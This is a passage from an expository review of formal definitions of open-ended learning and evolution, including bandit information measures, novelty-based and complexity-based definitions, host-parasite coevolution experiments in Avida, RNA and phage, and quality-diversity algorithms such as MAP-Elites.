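Rising rewards alone would be a poor test. If there are infinitely many arms and everybody knows that arm n pays n dollars, the agent can earn as much as it likes without finding out anything. Zhu and Van Roy instead measure how much an agent must know to earn a given reward. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

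B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A), among all ways of choosing an arm A that earn at least ρ on average

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment and the chosen arm, which measures how closely the choice depends on the environment. It is zero for an agent that chooses without regard to the environment. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two arms pays a dollar and which pays nothing. An agent that picks at random earns 50 cents on average, so the bit-equivalent of 50 cents is zero. To earn the dollar every time, the agent has to know the result of the toss, which takes log 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. To average 75 cents, it needs only a hint that is right three times out of four, which takes 0.13 nats.

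An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards over the first T rounds grow at least in proportion to T. Roughly, the rewards must keep getting more demanding at a steady rate.

Eight arms can never meet this condition. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one arm of eight, so

I(θ; A) ≤ log 8 ≈ 2.1 nats

No reward has a bit-equivalent above that figure, and the average stays below it however many rounds the agent plays. The agent may still learn far more than 2.1 nats about the arms. If each arm has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals a number with infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. Almost all of it is useless, because the agent only needs to know which arm has the highest reward.

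Adding arms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are infinitely many, and their average payments are independent draws from the same distribution. All untried arms look alike, so picking one takes no information, and we can number the arms in the order the agent first tries them. After T rounds the agent has tried at most T arms, so identifying the best of them takes at most log T nats. This limit is 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds and only doubles, to 13.8, after a million. Zhu and Van Roy suspect that independence is the cause, since nothing the agent learns about one arm applies to another. They also ruled out several standard bandits with related arms, because the agent gathers information too slowly in them.

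### A bandit with no end of useful facts

Their example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable" linear bandit, which resembles an infinite row of switches. An action turns on any finite number of switches, and the reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. Each value comes from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, so most switches lower the reward, but about 16 per cent raise it. An agent that knew which of the first m switches raise the reward, and turned on only those, would receive about m/12 per round on average.

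The values of the switches are independent, just like the arms in the previous example. The difference is that switches combine. An agent that has found a good switch can leave it on forever, so each discovery adds to every later reward. Luck can't replace knowledge, because Zhu and Van Roy proved that

B_ρ ≥ 2ρ

which means that each unit of expected reward takes at least two nats of information about the switches. Turning on exactly the switches that pay takes a little over five nats per unit, so the true price lies roughly between the two.

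A standard method called Thompson sampling fails in this environment. In each round, it draws a random guess about the environment from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the guess were right. In any such guess, about 16 per cent of the untested switches look profitable. Since there are infinitely many untested switches, the method tries to turn on infinitely many, which the rules forbid. Restricting it to the first M switches makes the action possible, but each untested switch it turns on loses 1 on average, and the expected reward tends to minus infinity as M grows. A small, fixed M avoids these losses but limits the bit-equivalent again. With ten switches there are 2¹⁰ possible actions, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed 6.9 nats.

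The agent succeeds when its learning target grows. It applies Thompson sampling to the first few switches, ignores the rest, and adds more over time. In the proof, each period is twice as long as the last, and the number of switches under study is a fixed fraction of the period's length. This gives the agent enough rounds to learn about these switches, and its reward per round grows in proportion to time. At two nats or more per unit of reward, the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time too. Zhu and Van Roy also proved that no agent can do better than linear growth in this bandit.

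A system can also meet the definition without gaining much useful capability. In a variant of the insatiable bandit, an S-shaped function converts the total into a reward between 0 and 1. Without observation noise, an agent that tests one switch at a time gets exponentially close to 1. Each time the remaining gap halves, the proven minimum for the bit-equivalent rises by about 1.4 nats, so this variant also counts as open-ended. But an improvement from 0.9999 to 0.99995 may have no practical value. The facts in these bandits also don't build on one another, since understanding switch 1,000 doesn't make switch 1,001 easier to understand.

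The larger limitation is that the definition covers only bandits. Zhu and Van Roy say the next step is to extend it to environments with changing situations. For now, it excludes Go, where every move changes the board, and evolution, where trees made giraffes possible. Their agent also needs a designer to set its sequence of targets in advance. Anyone extending the definition to science or an ecosystem would first have to specify the reward.

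### Asking only for something new

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, thought that earlier accounts combined open-endedness with other properties, such as autonomy and curiosity. To isolate the property specific to open-endedness, they required only that tokens new to the observer never stop appearing. A token can be anything, including a body, a goal or a policy, and the observer can be a person or an algorithm that measures difference.

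Because another new token always appears later, the process must produce infinitely many different tokens. This requirement rules out the lamp, which Hughes and colleagues' definition allows. It also separates open-ended learning from continual reinforcement learning as David Abel and colleagues define it, where the best agents never stop changing their policies but may keep switching among the same few.

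The definition also admits a stream of independent random numbers, as long as the observer counts each number as new. Sigaud and colleagues point out two more trivial cases themselves. An agent can set itself goals of counting to ever larger numbers, or of travelling at speeds ever closer to its maximum. An observer who tried to predict the goals would soon work out either pattern, and the goals would no longer have the novelty that Hughes and colleagues require. Difference alone is also a weak guide for a learner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that in a world where an agent can meet everything many times, an agent that seeks out whatever it has met least often ends up visiting everything equally often, and its learning stagnates.

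Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude trivial cases. One is to choose a demanding observer, who accepts only tokens that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new", though this brings back the vague wording that the formal definitions were supposed to replace. The other is to require two open-ended processes, one that keeps inventing new kinds of goal and another that generates goals of each kind, but they concede that the kinds could also differ in trivial ways. The main limitation they name is that their definition doesn't require the agent to improve over time. Zhu and Van Roy make the same criticism of Hughes and colleagues' definition. An agent that pulls a new independent arm in every round is open-ended by Sigaud and colleagues' definition if the observer counts each arm as new, but not by Zhu and Van Roy's.

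### Asking for complexity to grow

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, by Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil, defines open-endedness without an observer. Its basic requirement is that every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. Under one common measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, any process that keeps producing new strings meets this requirement. There are only finitely many programs below any given length, so the process must eventually exceed every level of complexity. A program that prints all strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) therefore qualifies.

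To exclude such programs, they propose "strong" open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps rising without significant drops. They combine it with measures that rate random strings as simple. One of these, sophistication, splits a description into a program that captures the structure and an input that supplies the random details, and counts only the length of the program. In *thoughts nov 15*, the blogger kvfrans explains sophistication using milk mixing into coffee. A short program that scatters particles at random can describe a fully mixed cup, while the swirls in a half-mixed cup need a longer one. Another measure, logical depth, is based on how long a computer takes to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible.

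The three definitions that apply to sequences of artifacts classify some very simple systems differently. The table assumes that the observer knows the rule, if there is one, and counts any difference as new.

| | Sigaud and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Strong growth in sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting upwards | Open-ended | Not | Not |
| Independent random numbers | Open-ended | Not | Not |
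| Random walk | Open-ended | Open-ended | Not |
| Lamp that switches at random | Not | Open-ended | Not |
| Ever more intricate designs that the observer can't learn from | Open-ended | Not | Open-ended |

The test in the last column handles noise most sensibly, but because it ignores observers, it also admits designs that nobody could ever understand. It could exclude worthwhile systems too. For example, a science might become less complex when one short law replaces many separate descriptions. A lasting series of such simplifications would fail the test, even though people learned from each one.

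### Why nobody could calculate the next adaptation

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used the strong version to prove a limit on prediction. In their model, an organism and its environment both follow fixed rules that are completely known. The organism is adapted at a given moment if a short program can compute the environment from the organism's state. For example, the program might take the organism's genetic code and a view of a grid, and return the location of food. If the organism is adapted infinitely often, and its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution under any of three related measures, including sophistication, then the times at which it is adapted are undecidable, and no algorithm can list them all or even an infinite selection of them.

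The proof works by contradiction. If a program could calculate the time of the i-th adaptation, anyone could reconstruct the i-th adapted state from that program, the rules of the system and the number i. The program and the rules have the same length for every i. For infinitely many values of i, the number is a random-looking string, which contributes no structure. The sophistication of those states can therefore hardly grow beyond a fixed level (the proof allows an extra term of order log log i). Strong open-ended evolution requires sophistication to keep rising, so no such program can exist.

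This is compatible with learnability, because an observer can get steadily better at predicting adapted states without having a formula for all of them. The theorem shows only that undecidability is necessary for open-endedness, so an undecidable system need not be open-ended. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every adequate measure of complexity but acknowledge that a known method for generating logically deep strings appears to contradict this.

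Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of strong open-ended evolution, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A program mutates, and the system keeps the mutant that runs longest before it stops. To avoid mutants that never stop, the system has to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do, so no computer can run the example. They admit that it may seem unnatural, and compare it to the biosphere, where extinction shows that an organism has failed to adapt, but there is no way to tell in advance that it will keep adapting.

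In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) took the theorem as a reason to look for mechanisms that resemble undecidability. They simulated networks of 100 on-off nodes, each following a logical rule, and added features such as context-dependent rules or random switching between sets of rules. Some of the altered networks kept entering new, long-lasting cycles, while the ordinary ones settled into a single pattern. However, 100 on-off nodes have only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the theorem assumes infinitely many, so these simulations don't test it.

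## Does competition make evolving things more complex?

Some definitions of open-endedness require complexity to keep growing, and competition is a plausible cause of that growth. If complicated bodies and behaviours beat simple ones, each side in a contest has to become more complicated to keep up. But complexity can also rise when nothing favours it, so an experiment on competition has to tell the two cases apart.

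### Complexity without a push

*Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts the analogy Gould used to illustrate his argument that complexity rose by drift. A drunkard staggers at random outside a bar, but the bar's wall blocks one side, so he strays away from it. The wall stands for the minimum complexity that life requires.

Suppose a lineage starts at this minimum. In each period it is equally likely to become one unit more complex or one unit less, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of dropping. After four periods, out of every 16 such lineages, on average 6 are at the minimum, 4 are one unit above it, 4 are two units above, 1 is three units above and 1 is four units above. The average has risen from 0 to about 1.2 units above the minimum, although no step favoured complexity. The minimum is still the most common level, much as bacteria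 still outnumber everything else.

The biologist Daniel McShea calls a trend like this passive. In a driven trend, the same bias acts on most lineages. *Evolutionary Trends* describes two ways to tell them apart. One is to watch the simplest organisms, which stay near the minimum in a passive trend and become more complex in a driven one. The other is to pick an ancestor well above the minimum and check whether most of its descendants are more complex. Miconi (2008) explains in *Evolution and Complexity* that even in a passive trend, selection may act strongly on every lineage, as long as it makes some more complex and others simpler.

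Biologists still disagree about why the most complex organisms became more complex. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* lists three rival explanations: random variation, harmless mutations that make an organism's parts depend on one another, and selection for a division of labour. It's hard to tell from fossils which is right, but in a simulation an experimenter can turn selection off and see whether complexity still grows.

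Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, compared evolution with and without natural selection in Polyworld, a simulated world where evolving neural networks control how creatures eat, fight and mate. They first ran the world normally and recorded every birth and death. Then they ran it again from the same start, with births and deaths at the same moments, but chose at random which creatures reproduced and which died. The population sizes matched exactly, but in the second run a creature's behaviour no longer affected its chances of survival or reproduction.

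Their measure of complexity was

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | all other neurons)

where H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how varied its activity is. The formula subtracts the part of each neuron's activity that the other neurons don't account for. If all neurons act independently, C is zero. If they all do the same thing, C is only as large as the entropy of one neuron. A high score requires activity that is both varied and connected.

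In ten pairs of runs, complexity at first grew faster under selection than under random drift. The founding creatures couldn't sustain their numbers, so they had to evolve or die out. This advantage faded after about 4,000 of the 30,000 time steps. The drifting populations overtook the selected ones by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead to the end, with a typical score of 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues infer that the selected creatures had found a way of life that was good enough, and that most further changes were harmful. Three of the ten selected populations made a second jump in complexity late in the run. When the team selected directly for complexity, the score reached about 0.9, but the creatures only spun in place.

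Complexity can rise even when selection favors simplicity. In *The Complexity Ratchet* (2018), digital organisms evolved in conditions where a simple structure worked best. In many runs they still became complex and kept growing more complex, although they were much less fit than the simple organisms in other runs. The paper attributes this to epistasis, where the effect of a mutation depends on the other mutations already present. A rise in complexity is therefore weak evidence that competition caused it unless the experiment also includes populations without opponents.

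### Arms races and the Red Queen

In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described evolution between enemies as an arms race. Faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which favour still faster cheetahs, and the extra speed may require more complicated muscles and skeletons. Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, from 1973, is the weaker claim that species must keep evolving because the species around them do, and that those that fail to keep up die out. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run just to stay in the same place.

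A Red Queen process can be cyclical. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, a rare type prospers until it becomes common, and eventually the first type returns. The water flea *Daphnia magna* and one of its parasites appear to behave like this, judging from eggs and spores that researchers revived from sediment of different ages.

An arms race has a direction, but not necessarily towards complexity. A gazelle might get faster by losing weight, for example. According to Miconi, many researchers cite Dawkins for the idea that arms races produce complexity, though Dawkins emphatically denied any necessary link. The idea requires the further assumption that the best response to a complex opponent is to become more complex.

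### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, tested the effect of parasites in Avida, the world of self-copying programs where Lenski and colleagues had evolved the function EQU. This time the programs mixed freely instead of living on a grid. To copy itself, a host had to obtain a resource by performing at least one of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, so the functions that earned a host its resource also exposed it to infection. Once it had infected a host, the parasite took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

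The programs have only one built-in logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. They have to build every other logic function by combining NANDs. Feeding the same digit into both inputs of a NAND reverses it, which is NOT, and a NAND followed by a NOT gives AND. A function's complexity is the smallest number of NANDs that can perform it, and a host's complexity is that of the most complex function it performs.

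| NANDs needed | Functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT |
| 4 | NOR, XOR |
| 5 | EQU |

Zaman and colleagues started 100 populations from a host that performed only the logic function NOT, and added parasites to half of them. Every function gave a host the same reward. The function EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

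Average complexity also rose in the populations without parasites, but slowly and not very far. Gould's model predicts this, because the first host was as simple as a host could be, and a mutant that performed no function could not reproduce. With parasites, complexity rose much faster and further, so drift can't account for the difference.

### Why hosts could not go back

Zaman and colleagues argue that an arms race is not enough to explain the growth in complexity. In Avida, a harder function gives a host no general protection, since a parasite that performs EQU can infect a host that performs EQU. Hosts also didn't need a harder function for their first escape, which in the vast majority of cases was from NOT to the equally simple NAND. If the parasites had then switched to NAND and lost NOT, the hosts could have gone back to NOT, and the two sides could have cycled forever without any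 host exceeding a complexity of 1.

In their view, parasites prevented this by keeping the ability to infect earlier types of host. A parasite that performs both NOT and NAND leaves a host no safe function simpler than AND. One that performs the five simplest functions leaves no safe function with a complexity below 3. Parasites in the experiment often performed four or five functions. Most hosts performed only one, because each extra function would have exposed them to more parasites. As the runs went on, the functions that gave the best protection became steadily more complex.

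The team then removed parts of this process to find out which ones mattered.

| Treatment | Host complexity compared with no parasites | Compared with full coevolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cured: the parasites disappear halfway | Higher | Lower |
| One mutant at a time: a single host type faces a single parasite type | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Frozen: the mix of parasites never changes | Higher | Lower |
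| Replayed: the mix changes as it did in an earlier run | Higher | Lower |

The populations cured of parasites show that host complexity keeps rising only while parasites are present. The cured hosts did keep some of the gain, since they were still more complex than hosts that had never been exposed to parasites.

In the one-mutant treatment, the team picked a single host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. Defence and counter-defence alternated as in an arms race, but the hosts became no more complex than those without parasites, so repeated counter-adaptation is not enough to increase complexity. The result also supports the explanation based on earlier hosts, because a parasite that faces only one type of host gains little from being able to infect earlier ones.

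The frozen parasites came from the midpoint of a coevolution run, when they were already diverse and most of the rise in host complexity had taken place. They raised complexity somewhat, but not as much as full coevolution did. In the replayed treatment, the parasites changed as they had in an earlier run, without responding to the current hosts. This ruled out change alone as the explanation, but the result is less clear-cut because the hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations, compared with 12 under full coevolution, and spent the rest of those runs without any parasites. Parasites that can't respond are presumably easier to eliminate, so the extinctions may be part of the effect of removing that response.

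Parasites changed how readily hosts could evolve. Zaman and colleagues tested every possible single mutation in the most common host of each population. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. This was partly because these hosts performed harder functions, but the difference remained significant when the team compared hosts with identical functions. Parasites also preserved variety. In a typical population with surviving parasites, the last common ancestor of all the hosts lived 3 per cent of the way into the run. Without parasites, it lived 70 per cent of the way in, so a single lineage had replaced all the others fairly recently.

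### Rewards can do the same work

EQU can also evolve without parasites. It did so in 23 of 50 populations in an experiment by Lenski and colleagues, but this depended on rewards for simpler functions. Performing a function that needed n NANDs multiplied a program's energy supply by 2ⁿ, so NOT doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. When they withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although these populations produced nearly twice as many different genomes on average.

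The programs in all these populations competed for energy and space, so competition alone was not enough to produce EQU. The programs also needed to benefit from the intermediate steps. In the 2003 experiment, the researchers provided that benefit by giving larger rewards for harder functions. In the 2014 experiment, the parasites provided it by making the simple functions dangerous. We can't tell from the 17 and 23 successes which method works better, because the later runs lasted five times as long and allowed populations four times as large.

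### Evidence from RNA and viruses

*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar contest between molecules. The researchers began with a single kind of RNA, about 2,040 units long, that carries the instructions for an enzyme that copies RNA. They placed it in tiny water droplets in oil, together with the machinery to make the enzyme. Copying errors soon produced a parasite of about 220 units, which had lost those instructions and relied on enzymes made from other RNA molecules. Every five hours, the researchers replaced 80 per cent of the droplets with fresh ones, for 120 rounds.

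New hosts and parasites appeared in turn. The team tested whether they had adapted to each other by mixing pairs in equal amounts and measuring how much each multiplied.

| Host | Parasite | Growth of the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Alpha, from round 13 | About 200-fold |
| From round 99 | Alpha, from round 13 | Negligible |
| From round 99 | Beta, from round 99 | About 20-fold |
| From round 115 | Beta, from round 99 | Less than 2-fold |
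| From round 115 | Gamma, from round 115 | About 20-fold |

This is good evidence of adaptation and counter-adaptation, but much weaker evidence of growing complexity. The beta and gamma parasites, at about 1,070 and 510 units, were longer than alpha, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had favoured shorter molecules, which copy faster. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the hosts' enzymes had evolved to favour RNA with a particular recognition site, and that the newer parasites could multiply because they retained part of it. But gamma was only half as long as beta, and the team did not show that the hosts had grown. Gamma could also hardly multiply with the host from round 99, so unlike the parasites in Avida, it had not kept the ability to exploit that earlier host. All of these results come from one long experiment.

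Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to round 240. By then three lineages of hosts and two of parasites coexisted fairly stably, and one host's enzyme copied all five. Two other runs that branched off about a third of the way through also produced several coexisting lineages. Complexity increased in the number of lineages and the links between them, not in the structure of any one molecule. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* supports the idea that parasites helped. In its simulations, one or two hosts with a parasite could persist under a wider range of conditions than hosts alone.

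Experiments with the virus lambda better test whether the opponent has to evolve too. Lambda infects the bacterium *E. coli* by attaching to a surface protein called LamB. Bacteria can become resistant by making less LamB, and in about a quarter of laboratory populations the virus then evolves the ability to use a different protein, OmpF, which takes at least four mutations.

Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, reconstructed how the virus had done this in one population. The first mutation helped it only against the original bacteria, and the next only against resistant ones. They then reran the contest from different starting points:

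- With the original virus and the original bacteria, the virus learned to use OmpF in 3 of 12 populations.
- With the original virus and bacteria that were already resistant, it did so in none of 12.
- With resistant bacteria and a virus that was only one or two mutations short of using OmpF, it did so in 16 of 24.

A difference between 3 and 0 successes could easily be luck, but if the usual success rate is one in four, the chance of no success in 12 attempts is only about 3 per cent. The third result shows that resistant bacteria don't prevent the change if the virus has already taken the earlier steps. Host resistance therefore has to come at the right time, and it does under coevolution because the bacteria come under pressure to resist only after the virus has improved. But Gupta and colleagues measured whether a new ability appeared, and a virus that uses a different protein isn't necessarily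 more complex.

### When selection simplifies

Miconi argues that these cases are exceptions to a broader pattern in which selection favours whatever works at the moment. He measures complexity by how many interacting parts produce a result and how much those parts differ. By this standard, selection has often simplified organisms. Dust mites have lost their stomachs, and some cave fish have lost their eyes. Infectious tumour cells in dogs and Tasmanian devils descend from mammals but now live as single-celled parasites. Miconi accepts that selection has also increased complexity in particular lineages, as with the large brains of primates, which use a lot of energy, but he doubts that this is the general rule.

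Coevolution in computers often fails in similar ways. A simple opponent may eliminate a complex one by exploiting a single weakness. The two sides may settle into mediocre strategies that neither gains by abandoning, or may cycle through a few simple behaviours. Competition can also cause such rapid change that a moderately complex design disappears before it leads to a better one.

Miconi nevertheless thinks that evolution can produce a sustained rise in maximum complexity under three conditions. Arbitrarily complex designs that work must be possible. The search must not impose an upper limit on complexity. And at any time, the possible mutations that lead to successful designs of equal or greater complexity must outnumber those that lead to designs that would make their own parents unsuccessful. The last condition is hard to check in advance because it depends on every mutation available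 at that moment, and a single new competitor can change whether it holds.

Competition can also reduce complexity in Avida. In another set of runs, Zaman and colleagues started with hosts and parasites that performed EQU, the hardest function. The hosts could now escape by switching to simpler functions, and their complexity fell rapidly. Once they had used up the simple functions that were easy to evolve, their complexity levelled off at about the same level as in the populations that had started from NOT. That level was higher than in populations without parasites, but no host in this world could exceed a complexity of 5 anyway. The parasites raised complexity because Avida has only a few simple functions and the parasites could cover most of them. If hosts had an unlimited supply of equally simple escapes, they could keep changing without becoming more complex.

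## Why confine competition to niches?

The parasites in Avida preserved variety among their hosts, but competition often destroys it. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with jointed bodies and neural controllers in a simulated physical world. Different runs produced different kinds of creature, but each run ended with a single body plan. Later systems had more flexible genetic codes and still converged. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) attributed this convergence to the way these systems selected parents.

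In most of these systems, all creatures compete on one measure, usually the distance they travel. Creatures whose bodies are easier to move score well early and fill the population before the others have had time to learn to move. The winning design may succeed because of an accident of the simulation, since four legs might work best in one physics engine and a worm-like body in another.

In nature, organisms compete mainly within their own niche or with connected niches. A cheetah is faster than an ant, but ants have not died out as a result, and bears don't suffer when bacteria reproduce quickly. A lineage that discovers a new way of life therefore escapes most of its rivals, which rewards the discovery of new niches. When all creatures compete on one scale, a new way of life offers no such escape.

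### Scoring a creature against its neighbours

Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with competition between similar bodies. They described each body by its height, its mass and its number of active joints, and rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 3. Their algorithm, novelty search with local competition, scores a creature as follows:

1. Simulate the creature and record its fitness, f(x), which is how far it travels.
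2. Find the k creatures with the most similar bodies, μ₁ to μₖ. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
3. Average the differences between its body and theirs. This is the score ρ(x) from plain novelty search, applied to bodies instead of behaviour.
4. Count how many of these neighbours it outperforms. This is the local competition score, L(x) = the number of μᵢ with f(μᵢ) < f(x).

The program then selects parents by comparing creatures on each of the two scores separately. One creature dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and the program favours creatures that no other dominates. A third score, which rewards genomes of unusual size, gives newly enlarged bodies time to become useful.

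Suppose the population contains these two creatures, and ignore the score for genome size:

| | Distance travelled | Novelty | Neighbours beaten, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, light hopper | 20 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Four-legged walker | 150 | 0.4 | 5 |

If the program compares creatures on distance and novelty, the walker beats the hopper on both and so dominates it. If the program uses the local score instead of distance, the walker still wins on novelty, but the hopper has a local score of 12 to the walker's 5. Neither now dominates the other, so the hopper can survive even though it travels less than a seventh as far. Its descendants can then improve at hopping, and each improvement counts because the program compares them with other tall, light creatures.

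Adding novelty to a global contest protects unusual bodies while they are rare. Unlike competition within niches, though, it does little to reward a hopper that moves slightly better than other hoppers but much worse than the walkers. The bodies that move most easily therefore still make up most of the population.

### More kinds of creature, but a slower champion

To test the idea, Lehman and Stanley ran four versions of the search 15 times each, with 1,000 creatures and 500 generations per run. They measured the greatest distance any creature travelled, how well the final population covered the range of possible bodies, and how well it exploited each niche. To measure exploitation, they divided the range of bodies into bins and compared the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had found there. They used logarithms of the distances, which differed by several orders of magnitude.

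| What the search rewarded | Greatest distance | Coverage of body types | Exploitation of niches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | Joint second | Worst | Below local competition |
| Novelty alone | Worst | Joint best | Below local competition |
| Novelty and global competition | Best | Third | Below local competition |
| Novelty and local competition | Joint second | Joint best | Best |

Global competition with novelty produced the fastest creature, but a typical run still converged on taller or heavier versions of one body plan. Novelty alone produced many bodies that couldn't move. A typical run with local competition contained worm-like creatures, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers together. Its top speed was lower because the population has a fixed size, so maintaining this variety leaves fewer places for each body plan.

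In the version with local competition, Lehman and Stanley also made the reward for unusual genome size local, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

None of the three measures captures complexity, so a population could fill every combination of height, mass and joints with simple creatures and then stop. Local competition can increase complexity only if complex designs descend from ancestors that would lose a global contest, and if the niches keep those ancestors alive long enough for the complex designs to evolve. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly with a simpler algorithm.

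### MAP-Elites, a map of the best designs

*Quality Diversity* (2016) puts novelty search with local competition in a family of algorithms that look for the best individual in each of many niches. These quality diversity algorithms treat all niches as equally important, even those where nothing performs well. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

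The user chooses a few features, such as height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell holds at most one design, the best found so far with those features. The program fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its design, and finds the cell that matches the copy's features. If that cell is empty or holds a design that performs worse, the program puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

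Here is a small map of robots with their speeds:

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 9 | empty |
| Medium height | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Tall | 2 | empty | 3 |

Suppose the search continues like this:

- The program picks the tall, light robot, which has the same one-in-seven chance as the fastest. Its mutant is tall, of medium weight, and has a speed of 1. The cell is empty, so the mutant moves in, although it is now the slowest robot on the map.
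- The robot with speed 12 produces a short mutant of medium weight with a speed of 8. This is faster than six of the eight robots on the map, but the occupant of its cell has a speed of 9, so the program discards it.
- The robot with speed 1 produces a tall, heavy mutant with a speed of 5, which replaces the robot with speed 3.
- The new tall, heavy robot produces a heavy mutant of medium height with a speed of 14. It replaces the robot with speed 7 and becomes the fastest on the map.

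The ancestors of the new champion had speeds of 2, 1 and 5. If all seven original robots had competed for seven places, the mutant with speed 1 would have been the worst and died out immediately, so the champion would not have evolved by this route.

Mouret and Clune also criticized the older algorithm. It compares local scores across the whole population, so a creature that beats 12 of its 15 nearest neighbours competes with distant creatures that beat 14 of theirs. Early in a run, those neighbours may not be similar, because few bodies exist yet. Creatures can also crowd into one region, leave once it is too crowded, and later return. MAP-Elites keeps the boundaries of each contest fixed.

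In one test, neural networks had to recognize patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites found better networks than both novelty search with local competition and a standard evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. With simulated soft robots, it filled far more of the map than two other methods, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than theirs. Designs from one run ranged from fast two-legged robots resembling rabbits to slow ones with a heavy, turtle-like shell. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary, and several of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

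### Do niches supply stepping stones?

In the retina experiment, Mouret and Clune traced how the best networks had evolved. Most parents were fairly near their offspring on the map, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks had crossed long distances through many different regions. Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better designs for each cell than separate searches that each worked on one cell. That is more direct evidence that the niches help one another.

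For some problems, there is a mathematical proof that confining competition to niches helps. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that used the same population size and mutations in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*. The only difference was that in the second algorithm, each offspring competed with the whole population to replace its worst member.

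One problem Qian and colleagues studied resembles choosing where to place a limited number of sensors, when each extra sensor adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. The best choice is hard to compute, so they asked how long each algorithm takes to get reasonably close. MAP-Elites, with one niche for each possible number of sensors, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value in an expected time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm with global competition needs exponential time on some versions of the problem to reach even about half of the best possible value.

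The niches help because a good set of five sensors can develop from a good set of four. The set of four may score lower than many mediocre sets of five, so global competition could eliminate it. In MAP-Elites, it survives because it competes only with other sets of four. The proof doesn't show that global competition fails on most problems, and Qian and colleagues chose a niche dimension that suited the task.

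In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) evolved simulated robots made of up to 20 modules, some of which had a movable joint. They compared MAP-Elites, with niches based on the number of modules of each kind, with a search that rewarded only distance travelled and one that also rewarded unusual bodies. They ran each method 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run, and MAP-Elites found the robots that travelled furthest.

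The team then moved the final populations to two harder terrains, one with a wide wall and one with rings of walls that grew taller. MAP-Elites did best again. But when the two other methods started from the MAP-Elites population, they did just as well. This suggests that the advantage came from the variety of bodies in the starting population, and that the search method mattered less once the terrain had changed.

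The robots' family trees also fit the idea of stepping stones. Robots from MAP-Elites had ancestors in more niches than robots from the other two methods. A statistical model based on how many niches the ancestors occupied and how well they performed accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in top performance. This correlation offers only limited support for the idea, because capable ancestors would tend to have capable descendants under any method. An earlier study by Nordmoen and colleagues had found no clear difference in performance. MAP-Elites performed better only after they changed it to favour parents whose offspring had recently won a place on the map.

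All this evidence concerns performance, and none of it shows that competition within niches leads to a lasting rise in complexity. The best evidence that complex functions need stepping stones is still the Avida experiment in which EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards.

### Niches that nobody chose

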